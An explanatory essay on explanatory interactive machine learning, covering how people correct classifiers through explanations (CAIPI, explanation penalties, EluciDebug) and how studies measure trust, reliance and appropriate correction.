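# How people respond to a model's explanations while correcting it, and whether trust tracks reliance

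## How a person corrects a model through its explanations

In explanatory interactive learning, a person helps train a machine-learning model by responding to its explanations. The model gives an answer and shows which parts of the input led to it, and the person can correct the answer, the reasons or both. Teso and Kersting set out the method under that name in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019). The idea that a teacher can tell a learning program which features matter, as well as the right answer, is older. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) traces it back at least to a 1990 proposal by Croft and Das.

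A model can reach the right answer for bad reasons, and a person who sees those reasons can object to them. Designers also hoped that people who could see and correct a model's reasons would trust it about as much as it deserved. Whether they do is a question more about people than about algorithms, but the experiments are hard to follow without knowing what a person can see and change, and how those changes affect the model.

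### A classifier that reads the wrong part of the film

Radiology technicians often place a small metal token in the corner of a chest X-ray, and the tokens differ from hospital to hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on films from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films. They scored the network by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it. Guessing would score 0.5. On new films from the same two institutions, the network scored 0.931, while ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. On films from a third hospital system, in Indiana, the network scored 0.815.

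Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital each film came from. It was right on more than 99.9% of films from the two institutions, and heat maps showed that it had learned to detect the token. The researchers inferred that a pneumonia network could use the same cue. A simplified, hypothetical version of this case is a classifier that predicts pneumonia from the token alone.

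Such shortcuts also appear in more recent models. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite an earlier classifier for collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on films that show a chest drain and 0.770 on films that don't. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the classifier did best on patients who had already been diagnosed. The paper's tests of MedCLIP, a newer medical model trained on images and text, again found signs of shortcuts, though the gap between films with and without drains was only 0.028.

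Applied to the token classifier, Teso and Kersting's algorithm CAIPI starts with a small set of labelled films and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It picks an unlabelled film, typically one for which the model's prediction is uncertain, because labelling that film improves the model most. The model predicts "pneumonia", and the program shows a radiologist the film, the prediction and a heat map, which is bright over the corner. The radiologist checks these and replies. The program then adds her reply to the training data, refits the model and picks the next film. The loop stops when the program reaches its limit on questions or the model is good enough. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes a whole family of such methods with the same four operations: select, explain, obtain feedback and revise.

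In CAIPI, the radiologist's task depends on whether the prediction and its explanation are right. If both are right, she does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the correct label and does not have to correct the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the part of the explanation that should not count. The token film is an example of this third case, because the patient does have pneumonia but the model predicted it for the wrong reason.

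A radiologist who could only correct labels would have nothing to correct in this film. If anything, approving it would make matters slightly worse, because the film would join the training data as another case in which the token and the disease occur together. Correcting the model's mistakes also helps less than one might expect, because the token does predict pneumonia at these two hospitals, and accurate labels from them, however many, will keep rewarding its use. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built the extreme version of this problem with tiny coloured images that either obeyed two rules (the four corners match; the three top-middle pixels all differ) or broke both. With such images, the labels can't show which rule a model should use, and their network learned the corner rule every time they trained it.

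### What the person sees and what she can change

The heat map is a local explanation, which means it explains why the model gave one particular output. For text, local explanations usually highlight words. LIME, the explanation program that Teso and Kersting used, produces variants of a document with some words missing, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, counting the variants closest to the original most. Words with positive weights push the model towards its answer, and words with negative weights push it away. To keep the display readable, the program allows only a few nonzero weights. Ross and colleagues looked at such explanations for a classifier, 94% accurate, that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. "Church" and "service" counted towards Christianity, as expected, but so did the number "13", and "edu",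 a fragment of an email address, counted towards atheism.

For images, the explanation is a region of the image. The input gradient finds it by measuring how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a late layer of the network instead, so it picks out coarse areas rather than single pixels. *CLARiTy* (2025) cites a case in which Grad-CAM revealed that a network associated chest drains with collapsed lungs. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview by Teso, Stammer and colleagues, also covers explanations that point to similar training examples or to high-level concepts, and global explanations, which summarise a whole model as a set of rules.

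None of these displays shows the model directly. LIME samples its variants at random, so it can return different explanations for the same prediction. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) ran it ten times and kept the components it selected most often. A model trained on little data may also produce arbitrarily bad explanations. Teso and Kersting warned that these could draw the person's attention to irrelevant parts of the item, and suggested hiding explanations for the first few rounds.

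The person can give feedback at two levels. For example, if a program sorts email into work and personal, and a colleague sends a message about baseball, telling the program "this one is personal" is instance-level feedback. Telling it that the word "baseball" should count towards "personal" is feature-level feedback. EluciDebug, an email sorter that Teso and colleagues treat as the first system of this kind, let users give feature-level feedback by changing the weights of words directly. This was possible because its naive Bayes classifier keeps a separate weight for each word. A deep network has no separate weight for "token in the corner", so the radiologist's mark has to change the network indirectly.

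### Two ways to put a correction into the model

CAIPI turns the person's marks into training data. For each component marked as irrelevant, it makes *c* copies of the film with the same label and changes only the marked part, by filling it with noise, giving it another value, or pasting in the same part from other training films of the same class. (Pasting would rarely remove the token. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia films in the two-hospital collection came from Mount Sinai, so the pasted corner would usually hold the same token.) The model then trains on copies with the same lungs and diagnosis but different corners, so the corner no longer helps it predict the diagnosis. For a linear classifier with weights *w*, the argument is almost exact. Two copies that both lie on the classifier's margin must get the same score, so *w* · (copy 1 − copy 2) = 0. Because the copies differ only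 in the marked part, the classifier can put little weight there.

Teso and Kersting tried this on 70,000 small pictures of clothing. They put a patch in a random corner of each picture. The patch's shade indicated the correct label in the training set but was unrelated to it in the test set. Without corrections, the network scored 97.8% in training and 48.2% on the test. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised the test score to 82.1%, and adding five raised it to 85.8%. The corrections came from a simulated annotator who marked every patch correctly, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a person who makes mistakes would achieve.

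Ross and colleagues left the data alone and changed what the training tries to minimise:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2, \qquad \text{where } g_{nd} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial \log p_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

There are *N* films, *K* possible diagnoses and *D* pixels per film. The first term is the standard penalty for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if film *n* has diagnosis *k* and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to that diagnosis. The last term, also standard, discourages large values among the model's parameters $\theta_i$. The middle term contains the person's correction. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if she marked pixel *d* of film *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The gradient $g_{nd}$ measures how much the sum of the model's log-probabilities over the diagnoses changes when pixel $x_{nd}$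 changes slightly. It is squared so that increases and decreases both count. Sensitivity to the marked corner therefore increases the penalty, and a film without marks adds nothing to this term.

The formula penalizes attention to irrelevant pixels but does not reward attention to relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this because a model that is confident about a film may rightly react only weakly to small changes in the lungs, and nobody knows in advance how strong the reaction should be. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each penalty. Accuracy on held-out data, the usual basis for choosing such constants, is a poor guide here because held-out films from the same hospitals carry the same tokens, so a model that relies on the tokens can still score well. Ross and colleagues advise raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are of similar size.

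On handwritten digits with a grey swatch in the corner that gave away the label, their uncorrected network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on a test with random swatches. With the penalty, it scored about 96%, matching the same network's accuracy on clean digits. On the tiny coloured images, marking only 50 examples (0.2% of the data) was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, provided that every training batch included some of them. Single pixels are hard for people to judge, so Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the penalty to the regions that Grad-CAM highlights instead.

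Their results also show that a good correction can lower a model's test accuracy. They trained a network to spot diseased sugar-beet leaves, and it relied partly on the background behind the leaf. Correcting it lowered accuracy from 99% to 95% on test images with the same misleading background, so someone who checked only those images would have concluded that the correction did harm. When they replaced the background with an average colour, the uncorrected network's accuracy fell to 50%, while the corrected network's fell only to 82%.

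The explanation can also mislead her by improving more than the model does. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compared the two routes on pictures of clothing with planted shortcuts. Training on copies that showed only the garment, similar to CAIPI's altered copies, raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points once the shortcut stopped working. Penalties on the explanation raised it by at most 1.6 points, yet moved up to 14 points more of the highlighting onto the garment. Teso and Kersting had found the two routes about equal on simpler pictures (85.3% with the penalty), so the ranking may depend on the network and the task. Still, a heat map that has shifted from the corner to the lungs is weak evidence that the model now relies on the lungs, especially when the training targeted the heat map itself.

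Both routes also need a shortcut that a person can point to. Dembinsky and colleagues got smaller and less reliable gains when the shortcut was a colour cast over the whole picture. The real X-rays resemble that case more than the simple example suggests. When Zech and colleagues divided films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the National Institutes of Health as the source with at least 95% certainty, so a radiologist who marked every token would have left most of the clues in place.

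### Trust, reliance and appropriate correction

Most researchers on people and machines take their vocabulary from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Stated trust is that attitude as the person reports it on a rating scale. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the model's output or acting on it. Appropriate correction means changing the outputs that are wrong and leaving the right ones alone. A radiologist who accepts every prediction relies on the model completely and corrects nothing. Even if she handles every output correctly, she can leave the model's use of the token uncorrected, because the output on the token film was right.

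Lee and See hold that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. People tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they don't, so a trust questionnaire is a reasonable instrument. But reliance also depends on time, effort, workload and the person's confidence in her own skill. A radiologist with forty films waiting may accept the predictions of a model that she rates poorly. Another may rate the model highly but still reread every film because she trusts herself more. A single trust rating also covers the model as a whole, while correction happens film by film, so a person whose overall trust is about right may still not know which film the model got wrong.

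People can rely on automation too much or too little. Misuse is relying on automation where it fails. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in while a faulty navigation system took the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that could help, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers. Lee and See call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the machine can do and "overtrust" when it exceeds that.

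Explanations looked like a way to get calibration. Teso and Kersting borrowed from psychology the view that trust between people rests on perceived competence, benevolence, understandability and directability, which is the power to step in quickly when something goes wrong. Benevolence makes little sense for a classifier, but the other three seemed achievable. A person could judge competence by watching the model over many rounds, explanations would make it understandable, and corrections would make it directable. If the heat map stayed on the token, her trust should fall, and she should stop accepting the predictions and mark the corner. If it moved to the lungs, her trust and reliance should rise together.

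That long chain of steps assumes that she notices the token, knows it is irrelevant, bothers to mark it, and gets an accurate picture of the result. Teso and colleagues pass on design principles from the makers of EluciDebug that address some of these steps. The system should show what effect each piece of feedback had, make changes easy to reverse, and never ignore feedback, because people who feel ignored may stop giving it. But the same overview notes that more control can make users markedly more satisfied. That satisfaction could raise a trust rating whether or not the model had improved. Teso and Kersting's own check on the hope was a questionnaire for 17 students, who watched a model learn and said what they believed about it but did not correct it.

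## How studies measure trust, reliance and correction

Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, and measure reliance and correction by recording what people do. Both kinds of measure have many versions, and researchers often give different versions the same name.

### Trust questionnaires

A trust questionnaire is usually a list of statements about a system. People mark how strongly they agree with each one, typically on a five- or seven-point scale, and the researchers average the answers. In 2000, Madsen and Gregor published one of the longer lists, for programs that help people make decisions. It has 25 statements, five each on reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. They range from modest ones, such as "The system analyzes problems consistently", to stronger ones about believing "the system rather than myself" when uncertain, or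 feeling a sense of loss if the system were gone.

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) condensed this and other scales into eight statements for systems that show explanations. People rate each statement from 1 to 5, including whether the tool's outputs are "very predictable", whether they are wary of it, and whether it does the task better than a novice would. Hoffman and colleagues meant the list for people who already know the system well, and recommended repeating it during a task because trust changes with experience. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) used four of the statements in experiments where people corrected a face detector.

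McKnight and colleagues' 2002 scales separate what a person believes about another party from whether they intend to depend on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies these scales to an AI adviser, calls the result "subjective reliance", and reports that it correlates moderately with following the advice.

Researchers often justify a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people's answers to the different items rise and fall together. Madsen and Gregor's scale reached 0.94. A high alpha shows that the answers are consistent across items, but not that the items measure trust or that what they measure affects behavior. A single question is quicker, but according to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), it is usually less reliable and reduces a complex attitude to one yes or no.

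Individual items can also mislead. A radiologist who has worked out that her classifier follows the metal token could strongly agree that its outputs are predictable, because she knows when it will fail. Finding the flaw would then raise her trust score. Other items are about reliance itself. Hoffman and colleagues' list includes feeling safe when relying on the tool, and one of the shortest scales they reviewed has only two questions, whether people trust the system and whether they are prepared to rely on it. If a scale like that correlates with behaviour, part of the correlation may arise only because people can predict their own behaviour.

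Some studies ask about perceived accuracy, meaning how often the person thinks the system is right. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) used perceived accuracy and trust as their two main measures in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. An accuracy estimate can be checked against the model's actual accuracy, while a trust rating has no known correct value. If a model gets 80 films in 100 right and a radiologist says 60, she has underestimated it by 20 points. But perceived accuracy is an imperfect stand-in for trust because it leaves out the person's view of her own skill. Pesenti and colleagues averaged their four items into a single index of perceived accuracy and trustworthiness, so their results can't show whether the two diverged.

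### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, call the agreement fraction:

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\text{decisions that match the system's}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

It overstates reliance whenever people would have reached the same answer alone. A radiologist who reads a film, concludes that it shows pneumonia and then sees the model's matching prediction has agreed with the model without relying on it. Many studies therefore ask for an answer first, then show the system's, then let the person revise. He and colleagues can then count only the cases where the two differed at first:

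$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{decisions switched to match the system's}}{\text{decisions that differed from the system's at first}}$$

Studies can also measure reliance when there is no correct answer. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, talked to an AI assistant that argued the budget was too high, and decided again. The researchers counted a change from approval to rejection as following the assistant.

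For numerical estimates, people can move part of the way towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a radiologist first measures a nodule at 10 mm, the model says 20 mm, and she settles on 14 mm, the weight of advice is 0.4. The measure is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the switch fraction cannot capture partial moves like this one, so studies of numerical estimates need the weight of advice.

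None of the three measures accounts for whether the advice was right, so someone who adopts every suggestion gets the top score regardless of the model's accuracy.

### The two-part measure of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, accounted for correctness by splitting the disagreements into two groups. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers those where the person was initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those where the person was initially right and the advice was wrong.

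$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where she switched to the right advice}}{\text{cases where she was wrong at first and the advice was right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where she kept her right answer}}{\text{cases where she was right at first and the advice was wrong}}$$

A person who always knew whether to trust the system's advice or her own answer would score 1 on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person's first answer matched the advice, because if she then keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the system or on herself.

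Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the advice was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, the average RAIR was 29.59% and the average RSR 71.87%. When the program highlighted the words behind its advice, RAIR rose to 38.87%, while RSR hardly changed, at 69.45%. Without explanations, people gave way to wrong advice about 28% of the time and to right advice about 30% of the time, which suggests they were mostly sticking to their first answers whether or not the advice was right. The researchers instead took the high RSR in this group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

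*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adapts the measure to language models and includes a ratio that reveals this, which is RAIR divided by (1 − RSR). A value of 1 means that people adopt right and wrong advice equally often. On the averages from the hotel experiment, the ratio is about 1.05 without explanations and 1.27 with them, so the explanations may have helped people tell right advice from wrong a little better. Individual scores are rough because people's first answers were right only slightly more than half the time, which left about four decisions for each person's RAIR and about four for their RSR.

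Reporting the two sides separately can change how we interpret a result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a single score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The paper cautions against interpreting the higher score as better discernment.

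Schemmer and colleagues' measure is poorly suited to explanatory interactive learning, because people normally see the model's output and explanation before giving an answer of their own. It also excludes cases where the person and the model make the same mistake. These cases provide little evidence about reliance, but they matter for correction because the mistake stays in the training data.

### Undercorrection, overcorrection and overlap

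Measures of correction compare the person's response with the truth and need no first answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had people check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and defined two error rates:

$$\text{undercorrection} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs marked as right}}{\text{all wrong outputs}} \qquad \text{overcorrection} = \frac{\text{right outputs marked as wrong}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

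Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and two reviewers check them all.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 64 | 78 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 16 | 2 |
| All outputs accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Undercorrection | 80% | 10% |
| Overcorrection | 20% | 2.5% |
| Outputs judged correctly | 68 | 96 |

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and two reviewers each have an agreement rate of 80%, meaning they accept four in five of its outputs. Reviewer A accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, while Reviewer B catches almost every error. Someone who looked only at how much they accept would call both reviewers well calibrated.

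Suppose two reviewers each accept 80 of 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. A trust questionnaire that predicted acceptance perfectly would give both reviewers the same score, so it would not show whether either had corrected the right outputs. For anyone who accepts 80, the undercorrection rate (errors accepted) is exactly four times the overcorrection rate (correct outputs rejected), but the two rates can range from 0% and 0% to 100% and 25%. Acceptance is informative about correction only when it is very high or very low. For example, a reviewer who accepts 98 outputs must have accepted at least 18 of the 20 errors.

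In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treat telling good recommendations from bad ones as a separate skill. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker on the same task, and calculate how much people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Reviewers A and B rely on the AI equally by this definition, so the gap between them comes entirely from the second kind of loss.

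Undercorrection as Beck and colleagues define it also counts whether people flag an error, not whether they repair it. Someone who marks a wrong figure as wrong and types in another wrong figure has not undercorrected. For image regions, Pesenti and colleagues used a measure that does register the quality of the repair. Their participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box where the model had supposedly found a face, and could confirm the box or move it. If *T* is the true box, *M* the model's box and *P* the box where the person left it, then

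$$\text{feedback accuracy} = \frac{\text{area of } T \cap P}{\text{area of } T} \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{\text{area of } M \cap P}{\text{area of } M}$$

All the boxes on a photograph are the same size. If the model's box misses the face completely and the person confirms it, her accuracy is 0 and her agreement with the model is 1. If she moves the box exactly onto the face, her accuracy is 1 and her agreement is 0. If she moves it somewhere that overlaps neither the correct box nor the model's original one, both are 0.

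When the model's box is right, *M* and *T* coincide, so accuracy and agreement are the same number and can't separately measure skill and reliance. When the model's box is wrong, it can still overlap the true one, so even someone who corrects it perfectly can score above zero for agreement. In Pesenti and colleagues' first experiment, half of the wrong boxes still covered a quarter of the face, so a person who corrected every one perfectly would have scored 0.125 for agreement on wrong boxes. The participants averaged 0.18. Different behaviours can also produce similar averages. Shifting a box by a tenth of its width and a tenth of its height leaves an overlap of 0.81, so an average of 0.80 on right boxes could mean that everyone was slightly careless or that people moved one box in five completely off the face and left the rest alone.

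### What recent studies measure

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed how researchers choose among these measures. They searched for studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and kept 22 of 729 results. They excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, so measurement across the field is probably less rigorous than their figures suggest.

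Sixteen of the 22 studies reported the accuracy of people's final decisions. Thirteen reported over-reliance, broadly accepting wrong advice, but only eight reported under-reliance, rejecting right advice. Ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. Eight used the agreement rate, and most of those also used the switch fraction. Twenty studies also collected ratings, most often of people's confidence in their own decisions. The review lists nine that asked about trust, but it misses at least one, since Schemmer and colleagues' experiment is in the sample and included four trust questions. Five of the nine combined a scale of trust in automation with both RAIR and RSR. He and Gadiraju co-wrote all five, so one circle of researchers produced much of this evidence.

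According to the review's own lists, only two studies reported both over-reliance and RAIR. That makes results hard to compare, because the definitions can give very different numbers for the same behaviour. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20 films. On ten of them the radiologist makes the same mistake before seeing its answer, and keeps it. On the other ten she starts out right but gives way on three. She has accepted 13 wrong outputs of 20, so her over-reliance is 65% by the older definition. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the ten films where she was right at first, which gives 30%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same three films by all initial disagreements, including those where the classifier was right. With 20 of those, the figure is 10%. (Two other formulas in that appendix contain misprints: weight of advice is upside down, and RSR has the same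 expression above and below the line.)

Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. They counted measures and did not pool correlations, so their conclusion rests on the distinction between trust and reliance and on the studies they cite. They note that researchers have rarely examined people's ability to contest or change a system's output. In 20 of the 22 studies, people gave an answer, saw the advice and chose whether to revise their answer, which is a different task from correcting a model.

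### Whether agreement counts as trust

Pesenti and colleagues describe agreement as a "behavioral measure" of trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, object to this usage and show the problem with two experiments from 2019. Lai and Tan defined trust as the share of cases in which people went along with the machine's prediction, and found that some explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a rating scale and found that their explanations made no difference. These results may not conflict, because Lai and Tan measured behaviour, while Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude.

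Scharowski and colleagues build on Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a related warning that people's dependence on a system does not show that the system deserves it.

Defenders of using "trust" for behaviour as well as reported attitudes can cite *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022), which distinguishes perceived trust from demonstrated trust and so treats both as trust. Pesenti and colleagues also argue that what people report often predicts their behaviour poorly. If trust matters because of what it leads people to do, behaviour looks like the better evidence. Some philosophers argue that people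 can only rely on machines, not trust them, because a machine cannot betray anyone. On that view, questionnaires about trust in machines are misnamed.

Scharowski and colleagues have the stronger position in this dispute, at least for studies of whether trust tracks reliance. Calling agreement "trust" settles that question by definition. Agreement is an especially poor sign of attitude when people are correcting a model, because it depends heavily on how accurate the model is. In the first session of Pesenti and colleagues' second experiment, average agreement was 0.42 with a model that was right 40% of the time, 0.57 at 60% and 0.70 at 80%. Agreement can rise like this without any change in trust, because a person who ignores the model and puts every box on the face will agree more often with a more accurate model.

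## Studies with systems that learned from the corrections

Researchers can measure how a correction changes a model only if the model learns from it. Many experiments on trust use simulated systems instead, because a model that retrains soon differs from one participant to the next. With a model that does learn, researchers lose that consistency but can check separately whether people's corrections were right, whether the model improved, and whether people's opinion of it improved.

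### What people suggest when no interface limits them

In 2007, programs that learned from their users typically let them say only that an answer was wrong, or what it should have been. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, studied what else people would say. They gave 13 students, none with a computer science background, pens and printed emails from the mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron. Two algorithms had sorted 122 messages into four folders: Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. Ripper, which learns if-then rules, matched the employee's choice of folder 75% of the time. Naive Bayes, which adds up a weight for each word, matched it 60% of the time.

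Each printout showed the predicted folder and one of three kinds of local explanation. Some gave the rule behind the choice, such as putting every message from a certain sender in Resume. Others listed up to five words that favoured the folder and up to five that counted against it. The rest showed a similar message from the same folder and highlighted the words the two had in common. The students spent 15 minutes on each kind, thinking aloud while they refiled messages and wrote on the paper. The researchers told them they were helping to improve a "virtual email assistant", but the algorithms had already finished and did not retrain. The study therefore shows what feedback people would give a learning system, but not how much the system would benefit.

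The students made 331 criticisms and suggestions, and 53% of these were about which words the program should use. Another 12% were about how much a word should count, 10% were about reading the message differently (recognising a web address, for instance), and 5% were about combining features, such as a first and last name. A further 4% involved relations that neither algorithm could represent, such as one student's request that replies go in the same folder as the message they answered. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing algorithms could have used about half of the feedback if given some knowledge of English and common sense. The display also influenced the feedback, with the word lists prompting 69% of the comments about how much a word should count and the similar messages prompting 63% of the suggestions to combine features.

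The students' filing was less impressive. They overruled the program on 28% of messages, rightly on 22% and wrongly on 6%. On another 22%, the student and the program both disagreed with the employee. These figures imply that the program was wrong on about 44% of the messages the students handled, and that they left about half of those errors uncorrected. They also changed about 11% of the program's right answers to wrong ones. In later experiments, these rates are called undercorrection and overcorrection. The undercorrection rate is harsh, because "right" here means the folder the employee had used. A stranger couldn't know all of the employee's habits, and the researchers suspected that the employee had misfiled some messages.

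The study contains very little about trust. Of the 499 remarks that the researchers classified, one was about trusting the system. The students also ranked the explanations, and their preferences did not always match their understanding. Three of the 13 liked the similar-message explanation best, but only one said it was the easiest to understand. Only four students correctly predicted where that method would file a new email. Several liked its tone because it opened with "Wow!"

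### Editing the words in EluciDebug

EluciDebug, the email sorter that lets people change the weights of words, acts on such suggestions at once. Stumpf and Burnett, who both worked on the 2007 study, helped to build it. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested a version that sorts messages into two topics. When a person opens a message, a panel explains the prediction with a cloud of words. A word's colour shows which topic it favours, and its size shows how strongly. The classifier also favours the fuller folder, so a bar chart below the cloud shows how many messages each folder holds.

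A second panel lists every word the classifier uses, with one bar for each topic. The person can drag a bar up or down, delete or add words, and undo any number of changes. While she types a new word, the program shows how many messages contain it. After each change, arrows show where the classifier has become more or less confident, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted topic has flipped.

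The bars work because of how naive Bayes estimates the probability of a word *w* in messages on topic *c*:

$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

$F_{wc}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the training messages on that topic. $p_{wc}$ is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1, which keeps the probability of an unseen word above zero. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. Suppose it uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in the hockey messages, and one of them, "goalie", has not occurred yet. The probability of "goalie" is (1 + 0)/(10 + 40), or 2%. If the person drags its hockey bar up until *p* is 11, the probability becomes 11/(20 + 40), or 18%, as if the word had occurred ten times in the hockey messages. A fixed *p* would matter less as labelled messages accumulated, so EluciDebug rescales it to keep the person's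 correction at full strength, even if the correction is mistaken.

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. The task was to separate newsgroup messages about hockey from messages about baseball. The classifier started with five labelled messages on each topic, 1,185 unlabelled ones, and the ten words that best distinguished the topics. Forty people used the full program, while 37 used a version that gave no explanations and accepted only labels. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the messages on a topic and rarely includes others.

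| Average per person | Labels only | Full EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | not possible | 61 |
| F1 of the classifier they worked with | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 after retraining on their labels, with all words | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Helpfulness rating (out of 6) | 4.3 | 4.8 |

People with the full program deleted most of the classifier's ten starting words and added about 35 of their own. Each of their actions raised F1 by 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for people who could only label. Their classifiers ended up with about 36 words and the others with ten, but the number of words probably doesn't explain the difference in F1 gains, because going from ten to 50 automatically chosen words brought no improvement in the researchers' tests.

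The fourth row of the table gives less support to word editing. The researchers discarded all the edits and retrained every classifier on the person's labels alone, this time using every word in the labelled messages. The labels-only group's classifiers rose to 0.94. The word-editing group's reached 0.87, slightly more than the 0.85 they had achieved with all their edits, so 47 labels in a less restricted classifier did about as much as those labels and 61 word edits in the original one. The word-editing group's labels were useful, and the labels-only group never did better for the same number of actions. But having word controls seems to have discouraged people from labelling. Three people in the word-editing group labelled nothing, while the least active person in the labels-only group labelled 56 messages.

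The 52% gain in understanding shows that people can read a list of the classifier's important words, which is useful, but it doesn't show that they came away understanding the model better. After the task, people read 12 short messages and explained how a similar classifier would sort them, and the researchers graded only the reasons. People who had used the full program had the list in front of them during this test, and the others did not. Most of the difference came from "subtle" words, which have no obvious link to a topic but happened to occur in the training messages. On those, the full-program group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others 2.8. Neither group had grasped the effect of folder size (1.8 and 0.6 out of 8), even though the full program had displayed it with every prediction.

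Kulesza and colleagues also report that people who understood the classifier better trained better ones, with a rank correlation of 0.28 across both groups combined. Since the full program improved both people's understanding and their classifiers, some correlation would appear even if understanding made no difference to anyone's corrections.

People found the full program a little more helpful and no more work. The researchers didn't ask whether people trusted it. The two versions differed in both their explanations and their controls, so the ratings can't show which of these people liked. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues later studied explanations with and without the chance to give feedback in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020).

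The accuracy figures are out of date, because a current language model can tell hockey messages from baseball messages without any training examples. The finding about people's behaviour may still apply. When people could edit the model's reasons, they gave it about a quarter as many labels.

### Fixes that help one case and harm the rest

EluciDebug's designers added the undo button because they knew that people could make a classifier worse. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) used experiments on people and computer simulations to examine how often edits help. People changed which features a model used for sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is positive or negative. On average, their changes did not improve the model. The changes could also make it worse on new texts through overfitting, which means learning accidental patterns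 in the training data.

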